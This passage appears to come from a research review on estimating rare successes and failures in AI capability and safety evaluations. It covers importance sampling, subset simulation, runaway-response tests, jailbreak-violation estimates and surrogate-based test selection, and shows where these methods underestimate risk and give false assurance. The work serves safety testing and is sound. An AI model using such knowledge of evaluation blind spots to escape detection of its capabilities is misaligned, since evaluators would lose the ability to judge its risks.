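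Developers can measure how steeply the success rate on a task rises more closely than outside testers can, because they can run the same task on versions of the model saved during training. If those versions go straight from failing every run to nearly always succeeding, the developer can't rely on a safety margin in the test score and needs warning signs from partial progress or easier tasks.

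## Experiments on rare successes and rare failures

A one-in-a-thousand chance of success can matter if an attacker can try thousands of times. A dangerous configuration can also matter even if only one user in a million would think of it. Engineers have methods for estimating such small probabilities, and researchers have recently begun to try them on language models.

### Three kinds of rarity

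A hazardous success can be rare for different reasons:

- **Rare success at one configuration.** The success probability p(x) is itself small, so nearly every run fails.
- **Rare configurations.** The model succeeds often at a few configurations, but few users would try them.
- **Untested configurations.** The success lies beyond the range that evaluators covered, for example at a larger compute budget.

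An overall success rate of 0.1% could mean that every configuration succeeds in one run out of a thousand, or that one configuration in a thousand always succeeds. An attacker would need many attempts in the first case, but only one in the second after learning which configuration works.

The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in 100 attempts, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. A threshold p* of 20% would place this configuration far inside the safe region. To keep the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts below 5%, an evaluator would need a p* of about 0.005%, or one in 19,500.

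Some attackers can't afford many attempts. The median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy was $168, and at that price a thousand attempts would cost $168,000. The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker can recognize a success. Repeated attempts don't help if the model makes the same mistake every time, and an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

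### The cost of direct sampling

The simplest way to estimate a small probability is to run the test many times and count the successes. With n runs and a true probability p, the standard error divided by p is roughly 1/√(np). Reducing this ratio to 10% takes about 100/p runs, which is 100,000 for a probability of one in a thousand and ten million for one in 100,000. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) consider ten million runs prohibitive even for a single image classifier.

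An evaluator may not need that much precision. Estimating a probability p with a relative error of 50% takes only 4/p runs, or 4,000 if p is one in a thousand. About 3,000 straight failures would rule out a p that high. Even these numbers of runs are impractical if each run lasts eight hours.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the cost by making failures more common in the test than they are in reality, then correcting for the change. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, describe the standard procedure, which has four steps:

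1. Choose a new input distribution q(x) that puts more inputs on the failure side than the real distribution f(x) does.
2. Draw inputs from q(x) and test each one.
3. Give each failure a weight of f(x)/q(x), and count each safe result as zero.
4. Average the results over all the tests.

Suppose a structure's only input is its load, and it fails when the load is more than 4 standard deviations above average. The failure probability is about 0.0032%, so direct sampling would take about 3.2 million tests to estimate this probability with a relative error of 10%. If an engineer instead draws loads from a normal distribution centred on the failure threshold, about half of the tests fail, and the same precision takes about 450 tests.

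The estimate can be badly wrong if q(x) misses part of the failure region. If the structure also fails below −4, the true failure probability is twice as high, but samples centred on 4 will practically never fall below −4, so the estimate will be half the true value even though its reported error is small. Helal and Elvira warn that methods that keep adjusting a single q(x) can concentrate on one failure region and miss the others. Their method maintains several distributions at once.

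In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested importance sampling on three very small language models. They fed the models random text from eight distributions, such as strings of Python code, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's most likely next token. They selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured by running each model on 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model calls.

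Wu and Hilton found that both of their importance-sampling methods beat direct sampling on average, but they scored every method after applying a correction fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. An evaluator facing an unknown probability would have no such known probabilities for fitting the correction. The scoring rule suits safety evaluation because it penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4.

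Importance sampling has to find some inputs that cause the event. Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need such inputs. It splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than direct sampling.

A developer could in principle use importance sampling to study rare success at one configuration, by making the model more likely to choose words that lead to success and weighting each run to correct for the change. But the weight would be a product of one probability ratio per token. If each ratio typically differed from 1 by 1%, the weights for runs of 100,000 tokens would vary so much that about 22,000 runs would provide only as much information as one unweighted run. The method is therefore much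 better suited to short answers than to long agent runs.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation doesn't require the engineer to guess where failures lie. It moves towards them in stages, using the value of g to judge which inputs are getting closer. Au and Beck published the method in 2001, and a typical version works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from f(x) and calculate g for each.
2. Choose a threshold b₁ so that the lowest 10% of the g values are at or below it.
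3. Take the 100 inputs in that group as starting points, and make a small random change to each. A rule that favors likelier inputs decides whether to accept the change, which keeps the samples faithful to f(x).
4. Test the changed input. If its g is above b₁, discard it and repeat the previous input. Nine such steps from each starting point bring the group back to 1,000.
5. Choose a lower threshold b₂ from the new group in the same way, and continue until the threshold reaches zero.
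6. Multiply 0.1 for every completed stage by the share of the last group that fails.

If the fourth group contains 233 failures, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or 0.0233%. The four groups take 1,000 + 3 × 900 = 3,700 tests. The relative error would be about 17% if the samples were independent, but it is larger because each input resembles the one it came from. With direct sampling, 3,700 tests would produce less than one failure on average.

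The reduction in tests grows as failures become rarer, because each tenfold drop in probability adds only one more stage. Wang and colleagues say that, with 20,000 samples per stage, estimating a probability of one in 100,000 takes about 100,000 tests, a hundredth as many as direct sampling.

### Adding a Kriging surrogate

Several thousand tests are still too many for a slow simulation, so engineers often run the stages of subset simulation on a Kriging surrogate and save the real tests for points that would improve it. *An Efficient Multiple-Point Active Kriging Method for Reliability Assessment* (Gouda, Battisti and colleagues, 2026) starts with about ten real tests, fits the surrogate, refines it with a learning function, and then runs subset simulation on it.

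At each stage they sort the most promising samples into clusters and build an importance-sampling distribution with a peak at each cluster, so the search can follow several failure regions at once. They then run real tests on points from the last stage, update the surrogate, and repeat until the learning function and the estimated error are both small.

| Failure regions | True failure probability | Average number of real tests | Error in the estimate |
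|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.0029% | 15 | 0.5% |
| Two | 0.335% | 27 | 5% |
| Four | 0.223% | 40 | 2% |

Subset simulation without a surrogate took 600 tests on the problem with two regions, and its estimate was 26% off. But all three problems are formulas with two inputs and exact results, so the earlier cautions about engineering benchmarks apply here.

### RARETRAP and runaway responses

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied subset simulation to language models with a method called RARETRAP. They studied two failures that waste computing power: responses of at least 20,000 tokens, and responses that repeat themselves almost endlessly. Their limit-state function is a severity threshold minus the severity of the response, so it reaches zero when the response is long or repetitive enough to count as a failure.

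Eshra and colleagues needed a distribution of prompts to calculate a probability. RARETRAP draws 200 random numbers and converts them into a 40-token prompt with the help of a second, usually smaller language model. They call this model a surrogate, but it only shapes the prompts and doesn't predict the results. The prompts are random strings rather than questions from users.

| Model tested | Response length | Tests | Estimated probability |
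|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 20,000 tokens | 200 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20,000 tokens | 1,900 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20,000 tokens | 2,800 | 0.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 20,000 tokens | 3,700 | 0.034% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium effort | 6,000 tokens | 3,700 | 0.023% |

RARETRAP produced an estimate in all 40 main tests on ten open-weight models. In 16 tests, it stopped after 200 prompts because at least a tenth of the prompts had already caused the failure. Ordinary sampling is enough for events that common. The other 24 tests took 1,900 to 3,700 prompts each.

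Eshra and colleagues checked RARETRAP against direct sampling in four cases, running it five times in each. The average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling in every case. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in these comparisons. Checking the lowest Claude estimate to within 10% would take about 430,000 prompts.

In a separate experiment, Eshra and colleagues raised the length threshold in four cases. Raising the threshold can't increase the true probability if the prompt distribution stays the same. But the estimate rose from 0.39% at 20,000 tokens to 0.76% at 32,768 for Qwen3-14B, and from 0.93% at 20,000 tokens to 1.5% at 100,000 for Nemotron-Nano-9B. Single estimates of this size may therefore be off by a factor of about two.

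The choice of prompt distribution mattered much more. Eshra and colleagues report that changing the model that shaped the prompts shifted some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. The largest change in their main results was for Nemotron-Nano-9B, whose probability of a runaway response fell from 54.5% to 0.93%. They describe their figures as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often users would see the problem.

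In the tests on Claude, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. That share fell to about 30% as the search moved towards longer responses. The estimates therefore describe the model and its filter together, and could change if the provider altered only the filter.

### SCARCE and learned progress scores

Response length is a ready-made measure of progress, but many failures have no obvious equivalent. Wang and colleagues designed SCARCE to learn such a measure from labelled examples. It scores a new example by how closely its internal representation resembles those of known failures, and uses this score for subset simulation.

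The first test of SCARCE used a small image classifier that reads handwritten digits, for which direct sampling could provide the true failure rate. The classifier misread slightly altered images about 0.40% of the time. SCARCE also gave 0.40%, while a standard version of subset simulation gave 0.96%.

They then estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, would violate its safety policy under attack. Here the score identifies responses that look like violations, and a correction converts their frequency into the frequency of actual violations:

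P(violation) = P(high score) × precision / recall.

Precision is the share of high-scoring responses that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that receive a high score. If 2% of responses score highly, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 80%, the estimated violation rate is 1.5%.

SCARCE's estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values, however, came from a limited number of conversations and had an average uncertainty of ±27.9%. The two sets of estimates agree, but this comparison can't show that SCARCE comes within 2.6% of the truth.

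The final figures also make the violations look rarer than they were. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and Wang and colleagues got the final figures by multiplying these rates by an assumed share of attackers among all users, such as one in a thousand. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the method can find a success that occurs in only one attack out of 10,000.

The correction also has to be calculated from data similar to the data it is applied to. When Wang and colleagues applied a correction from one style of attack to another, the error was about 42%. It fell to 2.9% after they recalculated precision and recall with labelled examples of the new style. An evaluator who has never seen a model complete a hazardous task has no successful examples from which to calculate precision or recall.

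SCARCE has a mathematical guarantee that, with 95% confidence, its estimate is at most 20 times the probability it is meant to measure. The guarantee does not limit underestimates, which are the errors that would lead an evaluator to wrongly conclude that a model is safe.

### Forecasts from smaller samples

Another approach is to measure common events and extrapolate to rarer ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each query's probability of producing an unwanted response, then forecasts the highest such probability in a much larger set of queries.

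They used extreme-value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample change as the sample grows. They converted each probability p into the score −ln(−ln p) and assumed that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Under this assumption, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

Suppose the highest probability is typically 0.1% among 100 queries and 1% among 1,000. The value of −ln p then falls from 6.9 to 4.6, which is a factor of two thirds. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries, the highest probability will be about 4.6% among 10,000 queries and 13% among 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit the line to only the ten highest scores, so a few unusual queries can change the forecast considerably.

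One set of tests used 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, while forecasts from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low in 72%.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which a developer can calculate without generating any responses. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 real responses to each of 10,000 queries. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when some query would produce useful information more than half of the time. A developer may be able to afford a million short answers but could not afford a million agent runs.

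All these forecasts concern Claude 3 and 3.5 models and extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the initial sample. Jones and colleagues assumed that later queries would come from the same distribution as the first ones, and they didn't test attackers who change their approach in response to the model. The method can therefore forecast the effect of more queries, but not of a new scaffold.

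Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, forecast how many tasks in a set a model will solve if it can make k attempts at each. The forecast depends on how success rates vary between tasks, as well as on their average. They model this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities between 0 and 1.

The table shows three sets of tasks with an average success rate of 1% per attempt. The last two columns give the share of tasks solved at least once.

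| How success varies between tasks | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 1% success probability | 63% | nearly 100% |
| Moderate variation (beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99) | 50% | 91% |
| Extreme variation (beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9) | 22% | 37% |

Kazdan and colleagues estimate the shape of the distribution from the number of successes on each task. They give extra attempts to the tasks with the fewest successes, because those tasks largely determine the results at high k. They checked the predictions for 10 to 1,000 attempts on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, using records of 10,000 attempts at each task. Their predictions were closer to the recorded results than those of two earlier methods, including a regression that sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

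The experiments used 10,000 attempts per task, too few to check success probabilities below about one in 10,000. The method also assumes that every attempt at a task has the same chance of success, so its forecasts could be too low for attackers who use error messages or earlier failures to improve the next attempt. A distribution fitted to many tasks can't determine the success probability of a particular hazardous task that the model has never completed.

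Other work from 2026 addresses rare success more directly. Eshra and colleagues cite papers by Dorman and colleagues and by Angell and colleagues that keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often random variation in the model's output leads to a rare or harmful response. They also describe an OpenAI method that simulates realistic use before a model is released. It can measure how often unwanted behaviour occurs, but it becomes imprecise when the behaviour is very rare.

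### Applying the methods to capability tests

Subset simulation works only if some measurement shows progress toward the failure before it occurs. RARETRAP used response length. For OLMo-3-7B, the median length was 66 tokens under direct sampling, 651 after one stage and 4,159 after two. Response length could rank the prompts even though most responses were far shorter than 20,000 tokens.

A pass-or-fail capability test gives no such ranking. If p is 0.001, a thousand runs will produce about one success and 999 identical failures, with no way to pick out the most promising 10%. RARETRAP had a milder form of this problem. In one setting, the threshold for Qwen3-14B did not advance between stages, and Eshra and colleagues give no estimate for it. They warn that ties between scores can bias the result.

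Graded milestones could help evaluators estimate a low success rate with fewer runs. Suppose a task has three milestones, and a run has a 10% chance of reaching each one from the one before. An evaluator could save the state of the test at every milestone and start new runs from there. With 2,700 runs per stage, or 8,100 in total, the relative error would be about 10% if all the saved states were equally promising. Direct sampling would need about 100,000 full runs for the same precision. Although 8,100 runs is still a large number, those started from later milestones would be shorter.

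The milestones have to reflect real progress towards success. Suppose most runs on a network attack follow an obvious route, reach four of five milestones and then always get stuck. A few runs use an unusual method that reaches no milestones until it suddenly succeeds. A search that keeps the runs with the most milestones will discard the unusual ones and put the probability of success close to zero. The model then looks safer than it is, and adding more stages would make this error worse.

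A typical RARETRAP estimate takes 3,700 tests, so a search for rare configurations would take 74,000 runs if an evaluator had to run each configuration 20 times. RARETRAP also relies on small random changes to the input, and there is no obvious small change from one scaffold to another. A Kriging surrogate could reduce the number of tests, as it did for Gouda and colleagues, but only if it predicted well across scaffolds.

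The largest obstacle is that evaluators have no agreed distribution for attackers' choices. If one evaluator assumes that 1% of attackers will try an unusual scaffold and another assumes 0.01%, their estimates of the failure probability can differ a hundredfold even if they agree about what the scaffold can do.

None of these methods replaces testing for configurations beyond the tested range. Importance sampling and subset simulation cover only the distribution the evaluator has defined, and forecasts from smaller samples depend on new cases resembling old ones. An evaluator worried about an untested scaffold, or about capability growth beyond the largest token budget tested, has to test it or make an assumption that the existing data can't confirm.

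### The dispute over failure probabilities

Some safety engineers reject the use of random-failure methods for AI altogether. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic software failures. Radiation, for example, can damage an electronic part unpredictably, and manufacturers can measure how often that happens. A software fault has a definite cause in the design, and only changing the design or a similar factor removes it. Khlaaf argues that treating such faults as random is technically infeasible and doesn't help uncover the design problems behind them.

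This argument applies to many capability results. If a model can break into a network only when its scaffold lets it keep notes, it fails systematically without them. An evaluator who reports that one configuration in 10,000 is dangerous is mostly reporting an assumption about which configurations users will choose. It would be more useful to report that the model needs notes to break in.

But evaluators can locate a capability boundary without a failure probability, as the beam example showed. This is compatible with Khlaaf's own proposal to define an AI system's operating conditions and assess its hazards within them. The search relies on the success probability p(x), but evaluators can measure that by repeating runs.

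This reply doesn't cover systematic faults in the test itself, such as a broken tool. Repeating the runs won't reveal them, so evaluators also have to read the records of failed runs.

The evaluator still needs a threshold, p*. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that society has no agreed limits for the risks of AI, and argue that democratic institutions should set them instead of the companies that build the systems. They cite a limit that the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed for nuclear power, about one death per 10,000 people per year. AI has no comparable figure from which an evaluator could derive p*. Evaluators can separate the measurement from the choice of threshold by reporting the boundary for several thresholds, such as 20%, 5% and 0.1%, although locating the boundary for the lowest will take by far the most runs.

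## Surrogate models tested on AI evaluations

Since 2025, several research teams have evaluated AI models using either surrogate models or simpler rules for choosing tests. The goal of most of this work is to estimate a model's average score on a benchmark, or to find its failures, without running every task.

### ProEval's two search rules

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that fits a Gaussian process to one model's results on a benchmark. The inputs are test questions, and f(x) is 1 if the model fails question x and 0 if it succeeds.

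ProEval bases its prior on other models' answers to the same questions. The prior mean for a question is the share of those models that failed it. The prior covariance between two questions is high if the same models tended to fail both, so when the new model fails one, the surrogate raises the predicted chance that the new model will fail the other.

To estimate the overall failure rate, ProEval averages the surrogate's predictions over every question, including the untested ones. It chooses the next question by how much the answer would reduce the variance of that average. The reduction is

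C(x)² / (k(x, x) + σ²),

where C(x) is the average covariance between x and all the questions in the benchmark, k(x, x) is the current variance at x, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose one question has a correlation of 0.6 with half of the benchmark and none with the other half, while another question with the same variance has a correlation of 0.1 with everything. C(x) is three times as large for the first question, so testing it reduces the variance nine times as much.

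ProEval uses a different rule to find failures. It considers only questions that the surrogate predicts the model will fail, and picks the one whose prediction is most uncertain. This rule is better for exploring a failure region than for tracing its edge, where U would concentrate the tests. ProEval can also prompt a language model with the selected questions to write harder ones. One version assigns a topic to each new question to vary the failures.

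### How much ProEval saved

Huang and colleagues tested 16 models on nine benchmarks with 700 to 2,000 questions each. The table compares random sampling with the version of ProEval that uses other models' scores. It shows each method's error in estimating the failure rate, in percentage points, after testing 1% of the questions on each of the seven text benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Flash: random | Gemini 2.5 Flash: ProEval | GPT-5.2: random | GPT-5.2: ProEval | GPT-3.5 Turbo: random | GPT-3.5 Turbo: ProEval |
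|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4.0 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 7.6 | 11.6 |
| SVAMP (school mathematics) | 6.5 | 0.5 | 6.4 | 1.1 | 8.3 | 12.2 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 6.2 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 8.8 | 5.8 |
| MMLU (law questions) | 6.3 | 0.6 | 6.1 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 13.7 |
| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 5.3 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 2.0 |
| ToxicChat (toxic chats) | 6.4 | 0.2 | 5.1 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
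| DICES (safety ratings) | 10.0 | 6.7 | 13.9 | 1.4 | 5.7 | 10.8 |

The random-sampling figures are averages of five runs, while each ProEval figure is a single result, because its choices are the same every time. Even so, the pattern for the two newer models is clear. ProEval did much worse on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model whose mistakes differ from those of the others. For that model, it was less accurate than random sampling on four of the seven benchmarks.

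The largest claimed reduction in questions is from ProEval, which estimated Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate on four benchmarks to within one percentage point, using 8 to 65 times fewer questions than random sampling and two other methods. It often needed only one or two questions. One or two answers reveal very little about a failure rate, so nearly all of this accuracy must come from the other models' scores. An evaluator also can't tell when the error has dropped below one point without already knowing the true rate.

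Huang and colleagues gave each method 100 tests to find failures in Gemini 2.5 Flash. When choosing from existing questions, ProEval found failures in 48% of its tests on StrategyQA, compared with 17% for random choice, and in 30% on GSM8K, compared with 7%. When a language model wrote new mathematics questions, guidance from the surrogate raised the failure rate from 7% to between 21% and 31%. The benefit was less consistent on reasoning questions, where one version that also assigned topics found failures in 26% of tests, compared with 30% without any guidance.

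Some of these failures may be faults in the questions. One question involves splitting 85 jelly beans equally between two bowls, though 85 is odd. Huang and colleagues checked 80 questions by hand and found that the model that wrote them had answered 90% correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash also made mistakes on the other eight, though one mistake was only in its reasoning, so Huang and colleagues consider the reported failure rates a lower bound.

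### When ProEval gives no estimate

The surrogate can predict poorly if the earlier models make different mistakes from the new one. On GSM8K, a poor choice of two source models produced an error up to 100 times as large as a good choice did. ProEval therefore groups models by which questions they fail on other benchmarks and builds the prior only from models in the new model's group. If the group contains fewer than three other models, ProEval abstains.

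In 78 trials, it abstained 17 times. The average error in the remaining 61 was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 3.9 points over all 78 when it grouped models but never abstained. However, using all the other models without grouping gave an average error of 2.8 points over all 78. The rule may therefore be more useful as a warning than as a way to improve accuracy.

A new frontier model is most likely to trigger the warning if it behaves unlike its predecessors. Abstaining is the right response, but the evaluator must then pay for ordinary testing in the case where a saving would be most valuable. ProEval also needs the model's results on other benchmarks before it can assign it to a group. When Huang and colleagues simulated a model with no earlier results, they used all the other models and didn't apply the rule.

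Models that differ in capability can also score alike on those other benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, but both would probably answer nearly every school mathematics question correctly, which could place them in the same group.

### Active testing with a smaller model

Active testing uses a surrogate to decide what to test but calculates the estimate from real results. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to models that classify text, for example by deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive. The surrogate is another language model, often a smaller one, with up to 50 labelled examples in its prompt. It predicts the correct label for every item in a large pool. The method then draws items at random, favoring those where the surrogate and the model being tested disagree most,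 because the tested model is more likely to be wrong on those items.

A plain average over these items would make the target look worse than it is. As in importance sampling, Berrada and colleagues correct for this by giving each result a weight:

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

N is the number of items in the pool, M is the total number of tests, m is this test's position in the sequence, and q is the method's probability of picking the item. Suppose the pool has 1,000 items and the budget is 50 tests. If the first item was five times as likely to be picked as under random sampling, its weight is about 0.24. If it was half as likely, its weight is about 1.95. With these weights, the estimate is correct on average no matter how poor the surrogate is.

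Active testing typically reduced the squared error by 25% to 50%. Random sampling would need 1.3 to 2 times as many tests to achieve the same reduction, because its squared error halves when the number of tests doubles. ProEval's largest claimed reduction in tests is far greater, but active testing's doesn't depend on the new model resembling earlier ones.

The surrogate still needs some ability at the task. Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, scored about 25% on a four-choice benchmark, which is no better than guessing. Using it as the surrogate on that benchmark gave estimates about as accurate as random sampling. The same was true of a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which scored 42%. A model too weak to attempt a hazardous task might be equally poor at predicting which parts of the task a frontier model can do.

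Faulty test items did more damage than a weak surrogate. In one experiment on film reviews, active testing with a strong surrogate had 3.4 times the squared error of random sampling after 400 tests. Many of the items on which the target model seemed most wrong were mislabeled, and the method kept choosing such items. The problem disappeared after Berrada and colleagues removed the 136 items with the highest losses, two thirds of which were mislabeled. A search for unexpected results in an agent evaluation could similarly use up its test budget on tasks with broken tools.

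### ACE's map of capabilities

*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) fits a Gaussian process over capabilities instead of single questions. In its system, ACE, a language model divides a subject into capabilities and writes tasks for each one. For mathematics, it produced 78 capabilities, such as solving linear equations, with about 109 tasks each. ACE converts each capability's description into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text's meaning, and reduces it to a point on a two-dimensional map. The Gaussian process is the surrogate, and it predicts the share of tasks a model will solve at each point.

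Afkanpour and colleagues compared two rules for choosing the next capability to test. One picks the point with the highest variance, and the other picks the point that would most reduce the average variance across the map. Both reduced the prediction error for the model o3-mini at a similar rate. The second reduced the surrogate's uncertainty faster, but that isn't a clear advantage without a matching gain in accuracy. Afkanpour and colleagues didn't report a comparison with random choice in these experiments, so it isn't clear that either rule reduces the number of tests needed.

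ACE assumes that performance changes smoothly across the map. This is plausible for many related topics, but tasks with similar descriptions can differ greatly in difficulty. "Break into a network with no defenders" and "break into a network with active defenders" would probably lie close together, and a model might succeed only at the first.

### Choosing tasks for agents

In *Evaluating More with Less* (November 2026), Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues compared ways of selecting tasks from ten agent benchmarks. Each benchmark has 45 to 607 tasks and published results for 12 to 101 agents, so they could compare each estimate from the selected tasks with the agent's full score without running any agents.

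Their 14 main strategies select tasks before the agent runs, and most use only information about the tasks, such as their descriptions. Category Partition sorts the tasks into groups by features such as type, software project and length, and takes one from each group in turn. Several other strategies start with the tasks that look hardest, in some cases according to a language model's ratings. A separate baseline favors tasks that about half of the other agents solved.

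The table shows four approaches on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, with a budget of 100 tasks. The figures are medians over 13 agents.

| Selection | Error in success rate (percentage points) | Failures found | Cost of running the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.3 | 27 | $45 |
| Category Partition | 1.8 | 29 | $47 |
| Hardest first, rated on several factors by a language model | 25.8 | 53 | $80 |
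| Solved by about half of other agents | 12.6 | 40 | $63 |

No strategy was best at both estimating success rates and finding failures. Category Partition had the lowest median error in estimating success rates on five of the ten benchmarks and was significantly better than random choice overall. On a set of programming contest problems, though, its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random choice. All six strategies that favored difficult tasks found significantly more failures than random choice but were significantly worse at estimating success rates.

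This trade-off is expected because a selection of hard tasks doesn't represent the whole benchmark. Active testing can use weights to correct for favoring some items, since every item has some chance of being selected. Selecting from the top of a fixed ranking always leaves out the lowest-ranked tasks, so weighting can't recover their results.

The advantage in finding failures also shrinks when measured per dollar, because harder tasks take more computation. On SWE-bench Verified, choosing tasks by the language model's ratings found 0.66 failures per dollar, compared with 0.61 for random choice. On a similar benchmark covering several programming languages, random choice found more failures per dollar.

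In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the important finding is usually that the model succeeds at a hazardous task. So an evaluator could reverse the ranking and start with the hazardous tasks that look easiest, but Asgari and colleagues didn't test this.

### Tasks vary while the configuration stays fixed

All of these methods choose questions, capabilities or tasks for a model with fixed settings. Asgari and colleagues include many scaffolds and execution limits in their data, but they treat each combination as a separate agent and select tasks for one agent at a time. Such a method can show which tasks one configuration completes, but locating a capability boundary requires finding which configurations complete a given hazardous task. Knowing that two questions are similar does not help predict whether two scaffolds will give similar results.

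A limited search of recent preprints found no study that fits a surrogate across elicitation, scaffold and compute to locate a capability boundary.

Two studies from autumn 2026 address closely related problems in different ways. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) considers a system in which a language model keeps proposing new scaffolds, and divides a budget among pairs of scaffolds and tasks to find the best scaffold. This would help an evaluator who wants the strongest available elicitation, but a search for the best scaffold does not need to test the weaker ones that determine where the boundary lies.

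*ScAn-Bench* (2026) uses surrogates to predict performance across training configurations. For models that process both images and text, a separate surrogate predicts whether training will fail to converge. This resembles the engineering methods that learn which side of a jump a point lies on before predicting its value. But the configurations in *ScAn-Bench* describe how developers train a model, so the surrogates don't predict how a finished model responds to a new scaffold or a larger token budget.

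Researchers could begin to test a direct application with existing records. TerminalBench 2.0, one of the benchmarks Asgari and colleagues used, has published results for 101 agents on 89 tasks. They could hide most of the agents' results on a task, fit a surrogate to the rest, and measure how often it wrongly predicts failure. The agents weren't chosen to cover the possible configurations evenly, so good predictions would be only a first step.

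### Are earlier models a sound prior?

Earlier models' scores can predict a new model's average score on familiar questions well. Huang and colleagues found positive correlations between the scores of every pair of models on StrategyQA and SVAMP, so questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the others. ProEval's estimates for GPT-5.2, one of the newest models in the study, beat random sampling on eight of nine benchmarks.

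The guide fails for a capability that no earlier model had. If every earlier model failed a question, its prior mean is 1 (certain failure) and its variance is zero. Its covariance with every other question is also zero, so results on other questions can't change its prediction. The selection rule for estimating the average gives the question a score of zero because, under the surrogate, testing it would not reduce uncertainty about the average. Even if the evaluator tests the question and the new model succeeds, the updated prediction is still certain failure.

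Suppose all the earlier models failed the same ten tasks in a benchmark of 100, and the new model can do all ten. Even if ProEval is exactly right about the other 90, it will underestimate the new model's success rate by ten percentage points. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, those ten tasks could be the only ones that matter. The evaluator would get a false assurance that the model is safe, with a reported uncertainty of zero on those tasks.

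Adding earlier models would help only if at least one of them had succeeded. Huang and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased, assuming that all models' scores come from the same Gaussian process. Their bound on the error is informative only when the number of earlier models grows faster than the number of questions. They suggest that developers could meet this condition by including versions saved during training. Testing those versions would reveal a new capability that appeared before training ended, but not one that depended on a scaffold nobody had tried.

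ProEval can avoid the zero variance by using embeddings of the questions. An unsolved task then keeps some uncertainty, and success on similar tasks can change the prediction for it. But that version lost much of the advantage. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, estimates from unadjusted embeddings were less accurate than random sampling on seven of the nine benchmarks. Graded milestones may be more useful, because earlier models that never completed a hazardous task may still have differed in how far they got.

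Using earlier models to choose tests is safer than using them to fill in missing results. If the earlier models are misleading, some tests are wasted, but the estimate still comes from the new model's own results. Berrada and colleagues also guarantee every task at least about a tenth of the selection probability it would have under random sampling. This keeps the estimate correct on average but does little to prevent missing a single new capability. If an evaluator runs 50 of 1,000 tasks, a task at that minimum has only about a 0.5% chance of being selected. Evaluators worried about particular hazardous tasks should therefore run them on every new model, whatever earlier models scored.
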